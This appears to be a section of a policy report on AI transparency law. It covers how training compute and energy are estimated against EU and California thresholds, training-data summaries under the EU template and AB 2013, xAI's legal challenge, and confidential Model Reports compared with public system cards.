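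Providers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the number they report. This tolerance is sensible for a forecast made before training ends, but it can leave unclear whether a model near the threshold has crossed it. For example, the true total for a model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

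The simpler method uses the size of the model and of its training data. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change.

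Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published enough to check the result. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which its model card rounds to about 15 trillion:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations for the largest Llama 3 model. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26.

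The Commission's other method starts from the hardware, as Heim and Koessler's formula does, but corrects for utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed that the developer achieved. Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the largest. During the main stages of training, each chip performed 380 to 430 trillion useful operations a second, or about 40% of its rated speed. At 400 trillion, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations. This is about 17% more than the Commission's first method gave from different inputs, a difference within the Commission's tolerance. Some of the chip-hours may have gone to restarts after failures or to later stages of training.

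Both methods can give badly wrong results if an input is poor. The formula needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters and estimates 1.3 × 10^24 operations for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above the EU's threshold.

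In the hardware method, the weak point is utilisation. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, gives about 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the main training run. The developers measured utilisation at 21% in that run and as low as 8% in another stage, and arrived at 5.7 × 10^22 operations in total. The Commission's own worked examples assume 50%. At that rate the main run alone would come to about 1.3 × 10^23, which is above the 10^23 mark that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, whereas the measured figure is below it. (*EngGPT2* classes the model as general-purpose anyway, which is possible because the mark is only indicative.)

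Utilisation can also be higher than expected. In *Thomson* (2026), developers applied the Commission's hardware method to a model they had trained on Nvidia B200 chips. Using measured utilisation, they calculated 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 2.2 times the figure from assuming 30% throughout. They also calculated an upper limit of 7.1 × 10^23 by assuming 100% utilisation. A developer far below a threshold can use such a limit to show that its model doesn't reach the threshold, without measuring utilisation.

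### From chip-hours to electricity

Meta's card also allows an estimate of energy. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, so

30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

This figure covers only the chips and assumes that they ran at full power throughout. The servers around them, the network and the cooling also need electricity. If these doubled the power per chip to 1.4 kilowatts, training the model would have used about 43 GWh.

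The same approach gives a rough figure for a model at California's threshold. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as Meta's did, and that it draws 1.4 kilowatts including everything around it. Then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 97 GWh.

This run would take almost six months on 16,384 chips, the largest number Meta used at once for Llama 3.1 405B, and 29 days on 100,000.

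The answer depends heavily on the two assumptions, as the following variations show. The power figures are guesses, except for the chip ratings used to calculate them.

| Scenario for 10^26 operations | Useful operations per second, per chip | Power per chip, all included | Chip-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 × 10^14 | 1.4 kW | 69 million | 97 GWh |
| Less overhead | 4 × 10^14 | 1.2 kW | 69 million | 83 GWh |
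| Lower utilisation | 3 × 10^14 | 1.4 kW | 93 million | 130 GWh |
| Lower utilisation and more overhead | 3 × 10^14 | 1.7 kW | 93 million | 157 GWh |
| Less precise arithmetic at twice the speed | 8 × 10^14 | 1.4 kW | 35 million | 49 GWh |
| B200 chips at 40% utilisation | 9 × 10^14 | 2.0 kW | 31 million | 62 GWh |

The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Developers can therefore use less precise arithmetic (see that row of the table) to save time and electricity without changing their compute total.

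Energy use is therefore a weak check on compute. In these scenarios, a run that used 97 GWh could have involved between about 0.6 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations. An official could be confident that the run crossed the EU's threshold, but couldn't tell whether it crossed California's unless the developer also disclosed the type of chip and its utilisation.

None of the scenarios includes abandoned runs or research experiments, so a company uses more electricity to develop a model than it uses for the final training run.

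### What developers have published

In the Llama 3.1 card, Meta reported chip-hours, power and greenhouse gas emissions for each model size. It estimated 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the largest model, based on the electricity grids where it was trained. Meta also reported a second figure of zero, because it matches its electricity use with renewable energy. Readers could not estimate how much electricity the training took from the zero alone.

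*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, published by the French developer Mistral AI in 2025, reports that the company's Large 2 model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water by January 2025, over a period that included 18 months of use. Two outside consultancies reviewed the study. According to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, it counts data centre construction, server manufacture, and even users' own equipment.

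Mistral's total is more than double Meta's, although Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Llama has 405 billion. Meta counted only the electricity for training, so the difference doesn't show that Mistral is less efficient. Mistral's study is better for judging a model's whole effect on the environment, but its combined total can't go in the Form's field for training energy.

In 2026, the developers of EngGPT2 and Thomson published their training compute calculations for each stage and compared the totals with the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Judging by the Transparency Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed less about the compute behind their 2025 flagship models. EngGPT2 and Thomson each used at most a tenth of the threshold amount. Their developers therefore lost little by publishing the figures and could use them to show that the stricter duties did not apply, which a company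 above the threshold could not do.

Some organisations that choose models also want this information. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, copies the Form's fields for training compute and energy into its documentation and adds a question on whether the provider has signed the Code's transparency chapter. Public agencies could make these figures a condition of purchase and so obtain information that EU law entitles only officials to see.

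### Why energy per prompt does not give training energy

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory that support them for 0.06, and idle backup machines and data-centre overhead for the rest. Under a narrower method that others had used, the same prompt came to 0.10 watt-hours.

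Google's study, in which the company carefully chose what to include, provides a rough check on the 1.4 kilowatts assumed above. Total energy was 1.72 times the energy of the active AI chips, whereas earlier estimates had assumed a factor of two. For a 700-watt chip, the lower factor gives about 1.2 kilowatts. But Google measured machines that were answering users, and training uses chips differently.

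Energy per prompt does not include the energy used in training, so a company that published only the per-prompt figure could double its training energy and report the same number. A developer trains a model once, so the training energy per prompt depends on how many prompts people send. The 21.6 GWh used by Llama's chips in training would add 21.6 watt-hours to each prompt if spread over a billion prompts, which is 90 times Google's median. If the model served a trillion prompts, training would add about 0.02 watt-hours to each, less than a tenth of the median.

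Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt is not enough to calculate even the total energy used for inference. A few very long tasks could use far more than the median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts may give a total that is much too low. Google would have to publish the mean energy per prompt and the number of prompts.

### The dispute over publishing compute

Developers' best argument for keeping training compute secret is competition. Rivals can estimate roughly what a model cost by converting its compute total into chip-hours and multiplying by the price of renting a chip. The total can also reveal the model's design. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used small experiments to predict the best combination of model size and data for a given compute budget. For 3.8 × 10^25 operations, it predicted 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it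 built. A rival that had run similar experiments could have guessed the model's size from the compute total alone.

The guess would be less reliable for many current models, because developers may train a small model on more data than the formula recommends to make it cheaper to run, and mixture-of-experts designs add another unknown. Someone who knows only the total compute also can't tell how a company divided it between initial training and later improvements, and these are the choices a company has most reason to hide.

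OpenAI also cited safety when it withheld details of GPT-4. That reason is hard to apply to a compute total, which wouldn't help anyone misuse the model. Publishing the total might encourage competitors to build bigger models, but they already know from announcements of new data centres that the leading companies are spending enormous sums.

A more practical objection is that published numbers could mislead. Two developers may count synthetic data differently, or one may omit the compute behind a parent model, and readers might still rank their figures as if they were comparable. Publishing the method as well would address this, and signatories of the Code already have to write it down. Publication would also require little extra work. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that providers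 already need to track training compute for other purposes under the Act, such as calculating energy use.

Critics also object that training compute leaves out the computing a model does when it answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold counts it. The EU's Form records the operations for a sample task, but no duty depends on the number. This omission is a good reason to add other measures to the law, but training compute decides which developers have to report as long as the thresholds use it.

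The strongest reason to publish training compute is that it would let the public check whether the law applies to a model. If a company releases a model in California without a transparency report, it may be breaking the law, or it may have trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer could deny that the model was a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, and a journalist would have no figure to check the claim against. Outsiders can often calculate training compute for open models, as *ÜberWeb* did for more than a dozen, because the developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens. They usually can't do this for the closed models that are most likely to exceed the threshold.

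In the EU, the AI Office can request a model's training compute figure, so at least one outside body can see it. The office still relies on the provider's estimate, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the law as assuming, without verification, that compute can be reliably measured or reported. Hugging Face similarly warns that training energy is fairly easy to calculate but hard to verify without trusting the developer. Published figures can also be false, but Meta's figures for Llama let anyone compare the compute total calculated from tokens with the total calculated from chip-hours and ask about a large gap.

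There are also environmental reasons to publish these figures. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reports that data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of global electricity demand in 2024 and that the International Energy Agency expects their demand to double by 2030. Without figures for individual models, researchers can't easily tell how much of that growth comes from training.

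Much of this conflict would disappear if companies published less precise numbers. The Form already gives national authorities only an order of magnitude for compute. A developer that published the same, or stated whether a model was above 10^25 and 10^26 operations, would give rivals little they could use and still let the public see which models need a report. Checking a claim that a model is just below a threshold would still require the detailed figures.

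## Training data and copyright summaries

The EU keeps compute and energy figures in a confidential file, but it requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training data. California requires a similar summary under AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53. System cards have been weak on this subject. They usually have a paragraph naming a few broad kinds of source, such as public web pages, partner material and text written by contractors.

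### What providers must publish in the EU

Providers of all general-purpose AI models must summarize their training data on a six-page form that the European Commission published in July 2025. They must post the summary on their website, and wherever else they publicly distribute the model, by the day the model enters the EU market.

The first section covers basic facts about the model and its data, such as the kinds of content, the languages and the month when collection ended. The provider gives the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom. Meta's voluntary card for Llama 3.1 gives a figure of about 15 trillion tokens, which is more precise than the law requires.

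The second section lists the sources, and the required detail varies widely. A provider must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all public datasets of its type (such as text) used in training. A provider that used 5 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name each dataset above 150 billion tokens and could describe the rest in general terms.

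The rules are strictest for websites that the provider scraped itself. The provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), state when they ran and how they behaved at paywalls, and describe the kinds of site they visited. It must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped 2 million domains would publish 200,000 names, while a start-up that scraped the same number would publish 1,000.

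An illustrator with a small website will probably not find the site on such a list, because the ranking favors sites with a lot of content. A novelist who writes on a big blogging platform may find only the platform's name. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the list.

A provider can also avoid the domain list by using someone else's crawl. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that trains on one of its snapshots has to name the snapshot and explain in general terms how it chose the parts it used. Anyone can look up which sites are in the archive, but not which ones the provider kept after filtering.

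For data licensed from rights holders, the provider states only that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. That doesn't help a newspaper that is negotiating its own licence and wants to know who else has one. The provider must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.

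Providers must disclose whether they trained the model on users' conversations with it and whether they used data from their other products, which they must describe. This could matter most for a company that also runs an email service or a social network.

The provider must name any model on the market that generated its synthetic training data and give some information about any unreleased models it used for this purpose. These requirements also cover distillation. The Commission's compute rules don't count the compute used to train the parent model, so the summary may be the only public document that shows how much a small model depends on a larger one.

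The provider never has to reveal what proportion of its data came from each source. A reader can learn that a model was trained on news sites and synthetic text without knowing whether news made up 1% of the total or half.

If the provider trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model covers only the data it added and names the original model. For models released before August 2025, providers may omit information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must explain the omissions.

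### The copyright policy

A provider can keep its copyright policy private, but it must disclose part of it in the third section of the template. There it must describe how it identified and respected rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining before and during data collection, including which technical signals it honored, such as robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid. If the provider got a dataset from someone else, it must describe that supplier's practice. The Commission encourages providers to link to a summary of the full policy if they have published one.

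The crawler names a provider discloses may be more useful to publishers than the list of domains. A publisher that has opted out can search its server logs for those crawlers, and a visit after the opt-out would be evidence that the provider broke its stated policy.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data. Rights holders have to pursue that themselves, through mediation or the courts.

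### The first summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although the duty to publish had applied for five months and several of those providers had updated their models. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, so a company risked little by waiting.

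Blankvoort and colleagues also built a quality test with 242 measures. It scores transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) separately from usefulness (whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it). This distinction matters because a provider could complete every field and still leave a photographer unable to tell whether she has a copyright claim.

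### California's AB 2013

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, a year before SB 53, and both laws took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since January 2022. It has no compute or revenue threshold, and it also covers companies that substantially change someone else's model by fine-tuning it. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, which Mondaq lists. The table compares these topics with the EU template.

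| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; descriptions of most others | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates and top domains | No separate item |
| Purpose of the data | No separate item | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |
| Amount | One of three ranges for each type | Number of data points, in general ranges |
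| Kinds of data | Types of content and languages | Types of data points |
| Copyright | How the provider respects opt-outs | Whether the data include protected works or are all in the public domain |
| Licences | Whether rights holders licensed any data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| People's data | Whether user data went into training, and from which products | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
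| Cleaning | Steps to remove illegal content | Any cleaning or other changes, and why |
| Dates | Crawling period and latest collection date | Collection period and date of first use |
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider used it, and which models made it | Whether the developer used it |

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries, and neither names any datasets. According to Mondaq, OpenAI's summary briefly covers all twelve topics, while Anthropic's addresses them one by one with more explanation. Both companies list the same broad sources: public information, private data from partners, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data. Anthropic adds that it collects public pages with a general-purpose crawler.

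OpenAI's list of sources is about as detailed as the paragraph on training data in a typical system card. The posting goes further in its direct answers to legal questions. OpenAI acknowledges that its data include material that "may be protected by copyright" and may contain personal information and aggregate consumer information. The posting also gives a start date for data collection of around 2018, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). But it groups data across OpenAI's systems, so readers can't use it to compare the data for different models, whereas a system card covers a particular model.

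A summary that followed the EU template would reveal far more, including domain names. Answers as general as OpenAI's may not satisfy AB 2013 either, since the law calls for the "sources or owners" of datasets and both companies named categories instead. The law has no penalty of its own, but according to Popular AI, the state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

### xAI's claims against AB 2013

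On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, develops the Grok models. In January it asked the judge for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague.

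The property claim starts from the definition of a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI says this definition covers the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. The company restricts access to this information and makes employees sign confidentiality agreements. If most developers train on court websites and one also finds a less obvious source of legal texts, its model may answer legal questions better until rivals learn of the source and use it too.

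The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. xAI argues that the core of this property is the right to keep others out. Since publication destroys that right, xAI argues, a duty to publish is an outright taking, like the seizure of land. If that argument fails, xAI argues that the law is a "regulatory taking", a rule so damaging that the state must pay the owner for it. Courts identify regulatory takings by weighing the owner's loss, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

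Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts both versions. He knows of no one who has won an outright-taking claim over trade secrets, and he points out that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how the filter works. He also argues that xAI could not safely assume a new industry would stay unregulated in California, which already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. California can say that disclosure is a condition of doing business there, but he concedes that this is less convincing for systems released before the law existed. He also concedes that some of the public's interest might be met by giving the information to regulators alone.

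xAI's own conduct is awkward for the property claim. As a precaution, it posted a summary that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets. If that summary complies with the law, California has taken nothing. xAI answers that the state may find the summary inadequate and demand more. The fear is not baseless, because the statute doesn't define "high-level" or "dataset", and its twelve topics are only a minimum. xAI's vagueness claim rests on the same gaps.

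The First Amendment claim depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI says AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and even favors a viewpoint, since legislators hoped the summaries would help expose bias. On that view, California must satisfy strict scrutiny by proving that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California replies that facts about a product help customers choose and are "classic commercial speech", according to its brief as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts review rules on commercial speech less strictly.

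The two sides also disagree about whether anyone but a competitor needs the information. xAI says customers care how well a model performs, which they can learn from its model cards. Hattingh answers that collection dates show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and that information about sources helps researchers judge whether the training data included test questions. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who filed a brief for California, add in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could inspect it.

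These are good reasons to name datasets, but OpenAI and Anthropic named none. A summary that mentions only "publicly available" data would not have led anyone to the abuse material. Allowing more general summaries is a problem for both sides, because such summaries pose less of a threat to xAI's secrets and give California's consumers less information.

### The ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Popular AI reports that he treated the summaries as likely commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than xAI wanted. On the property claim, Weld (2026) reports in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law* that xAI had not shown that the law would reach its trade secrets. The judge was not persuaded by the vagueness claim either. These were early findings about xAI's chances of success, and he did not rule that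 the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused his own case in the meantime. Three appeals judges heard the arguments on 18 November. They appeared skeptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, describes the hearing, and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure rules on drug prices and climate. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to post their summaries.

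The climate decision, from 9 November, partly supports each side. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because such reports are commercial speech. The court blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers. Those reports concern other people's conduct, and companies may only be able to estimate the figures. Most of AB 2013 looks like the first kind of requirement, since a developer knows what data it collected and how it cleaned them, but the copyright status of billions of scraped pages is harder for it to know.

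The court also blocked a separate law that made companies report their climate risks, because it considered those reports noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. That could matter more for SB 53 than for AB 2013, since a summary of catastrophic risk resembles a climate-risk report more than a list of data sources. Whitmer and Rashkovich warn that a First Amendment victory for xAI would show others how to challenge SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Hattingh thinks SB 53 is safer from the property claim, because it lets developers withhold trade secrets and AB 2013 does not.

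## Confidential files for regulators and public system cards

A developer that refuses to publish information may still give it to a regulator in confidence. The EU relies on confidential disclosure for most of the documentation it requires. The same test of a model can therefore appear in several documents, with more detail for some readers than for others.

### One virology test in four documents

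GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on OpenAI's virology test, against a threshold of 31%. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and Astra is presumably a model with systemic risk, so information about this test should pass through four channels. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's full text, which sets out what companies and officials can expect to receive.

The public has the system card, which gives the score, the threshold and OpenAI's conclusion about the risk.

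A company that builds a laboratory assistant on Astra is a downstream provider. It does not automatically receive anything about the virology test, because the Model Documentation Form has no field for test results. It can ask OpenAI for more information if it needs this to understand what the model can and can't do in its product, and signatories must publish contact details for such requests. The company would probably care more about which legitimate virology questions the model refuses to answer than about the score. OpenAI could tell the company which questions those are and still withhold the test as a trade secret.

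The technical documentation contains much more. Annex XI requires a detailed account of tests and results, and signatories must also be able to show how they made key decisions and why they chose particular methods, so an official could find out how OpenAI arrived at 31%. The company may wait until the AI Office asks before assembling the records of its decisions.

The Model Report, which the AI Office receives automatically, should explain how OpenAI ran and scored the virology test and include the random sample answers that the Code requires. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company may redact only what national security law requires it to, an exception that could matter for a US developer whose biology tests draw on classified work.

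| Channel | Who reads it | When | What it should contain about the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | At release | At least a summary of the assessment and result, under California law; OpenAI added the score and threshold |
| Information for downstream providers | Companies building on the model | At release, with more on request | No test results by default; abilities and limits if the company needs them |
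| Technical documentation | AI Office; national authorities through it | On request | Detailed methods, results and safeguards |
| Model Report | AI Office | By launch, or shortly after with an interim report | Full results, method, human comparison and sample answers |

The Model Report also covers subjects that a company would be unlikely to put in a system card, because competitors would learn a great deal from them. Signatories must outline the techniques they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months. They must also report discoveries that change the risks, such as a new design that makes training much cheaper.

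### What Article 78 requires of officials

Companies would have good reason to resist handing over this material if officials could pass it on. According to the introduction to the Code's Transparency chapter, Article 78 of the AI Act requires anyone who receives information from the Form to respect its confidentiality, and in particular to protect intellectual property and trade secrets. Recipients must also have adequate cybersecurity, which is important for biology because a file describing how to get around a model's safeguards would be worth stealing.

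The Commission may also hire outside experts. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules under which the Commission would check experts' ownership, funding and contracts for ties that could compromise their independence. The Commission would also have to protect the sensitive information involved.

Confidentiality also limits what officials can tell other researchers. An AI Office specialist who decides that a virology test is too easy can question the company, but can't simply post the test and the model's answers online for virologists to review.

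### Dialogue, requests and evaluations

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and says that the AI Office has received information from providers and held such talks since 2025. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. The statement does not give the number of Model Reports received, name the models they cover or describe what officials thought of the reports.

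If talks are not enough, the Commission has stronger powers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the relevant articles as they stand after the July amendments:

- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
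- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it has is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.
- **Article 93** lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

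Suppose a company reports a low virology score, but the sample answers in its Model Report show that the model often refused to answer. Officials would want to know how the model scores when it doesn't refuse. They could ask in a dialogue, demand the missing results under Article 91 and, if the reply was still inadequate, run the test themselves. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

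People outside the Commission can also prompt an investigation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. Downstream providers can file complaints. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers. If a company leaves a bad result out of its Model Report, an employee who knows about the omission may be the only person who can report it.

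### The first binding requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes the post.

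Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after launch, and reportedly went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. It required them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. In the second set, the Commission used a confidential procedure to obtain information that the companies should already have made public.

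It is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, counted more than 30 companies across the safety and copyright requests combined, whereas Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone.

Regnier declined to name the recipients because, he said, these were only requests for information and talks with all the companies were continuing. He confirmed recent discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but would not say whether either had received a formal request. A later cash.ch article, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names both in its headline as companies Brussels wanted information from about attacks by their models.

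By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies to its requests for information from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had sent requests to Chinese developers as well. A request can precede a formal investigation, but it does not mean that the company broke the law. Unlike a journalist asking the same question, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer.

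### When the public gets a summary of the Model Report

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories must publish a summary of each Model Report, but only "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken those safeguards if published.

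The Code does not define "necessary", which leaves room for argument about when a summary must be published. The company will presumably make the first judgment. For example, if a model can help a novice with a dangerous virus, firms that make DNA to order may need to screen their customers more carefully. They can do so only if they know about the model, so publishing a summary would help reduce the risk. But the company could reply that it had already warned those firms privately.

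No summary is necessary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already gone through the full process. This could exempt many smaller or less capable models, even though customers may use them more than the flagship.

A system card can probably serve as the summary, because the Code does not prescribe a format or title. Astra's card gives the model's risk levels, describes its safeguards, and contains far more test results than Measure 10.2 requires. But a company that uses its card as the summary does not have to say so in the card, so an outsider who finds no document called a "Model Report summary" can't conclude that the company has failed to publish one.

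A signatory may also publish the whole Model Report, because the Code lets companies give the AI Office access through a public link instead of a secure channel. A company is unlikely to do this for a frontier model because the report includes sample answers and development plans, but it could publish most of the report and send the rest separately.

### California has no confidential release file

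In California, officials read the same release report as the public. A large developer does not have to send the state the tests behind its published summaries, and the confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services cover only internal use. If OpenAI had published only a sentence about Astra's virology test, SB 53's reporting rules would not have required it to give the state the score.

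The release report therefore does little to help the state verify what companies claim. Officials can compare public documents, listen to whistleblowers and study incident reports, but they would need other means to find out whether a test was sound. *Trust but Verify* urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The US federal government may know more about frontier models than California does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before their release. These agreements are voluntary, and California does not automatically receive what the center learns about a model's biology skills.

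California's approach does have the advantage that anyone with the relevant knowledge can spot a false statement in a release report. A virologist who recognizes a misleading claim can alert the Attorney General, who can seek a penalty from a large developer. In the EU, the virologist would never see a false statement in a Model Report.

### Detailed files or public scrutiny

Publishing biology evaluations in full would be reckless because good virology questions and their correct answers could help someone cause an outbreak. It would also spoil the test, since later models could learn the answers in training. A confidential file can include this material, so trained officials can check whether the model's answers deserve the score the company reports.

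Officials may not have time for such checks. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, published before enforcement began, gives in its title the number of staff who worked on AI safety. Those 40 people cover cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation as well as biology. They also have to read long reports from several of the world's largest technology companies and, since August, review replies to binding requests. The scientific panel can help, although it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

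More people can review a public report than a confidential file, and some reviewers have found problems. Reed and colleagues supplied the expert scores missing from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and SecureBio found an improvement in o3 that OpenAI's easier virology test had not shown. An official could have done the same in private, but the public would not have known whether anyone had, or whether the company had changed its conclusion as a result.

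The right to complain doesn't fully solve this. Under Article 89, a downstream provider must describe the relevant facts and explain why it thinks a company broke the rules. The provider can do that if the company refused to give it information, but it can hardly do so for a badly designed biology test in a Model Report it has never read.

After a model's launch, the Code generally requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain safety rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

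An evaluator with this access could test a model on new virology questions and publish a score that contradicts the system card. That score would be more convincing evidence of a wrong conclusion than the company's own account. The evaluator still couldn't tell whether the company had missed the higher ability or had reported it to the AI Office and accepted the risk. Companies also choose the evaluators, though using criteria they must publish.

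For most biology tests, the two sides are arguing about different information. Outsiders need to know the score, which version of the test the company used, how experts performed and how hard testers tried to get the model to perform its best. Reed and colleagues used this kind of information to find the problems they reported, and none of it would teach anyone to handle a virus. Companies can give the questions, the answers and the ways around a model's safeguards to officials alone. The EU's rules protect this second kind of information well, but neither they nor California's rules guarantee that the public gets the first kind.

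### Whether confidential reporting makes public cards thinner

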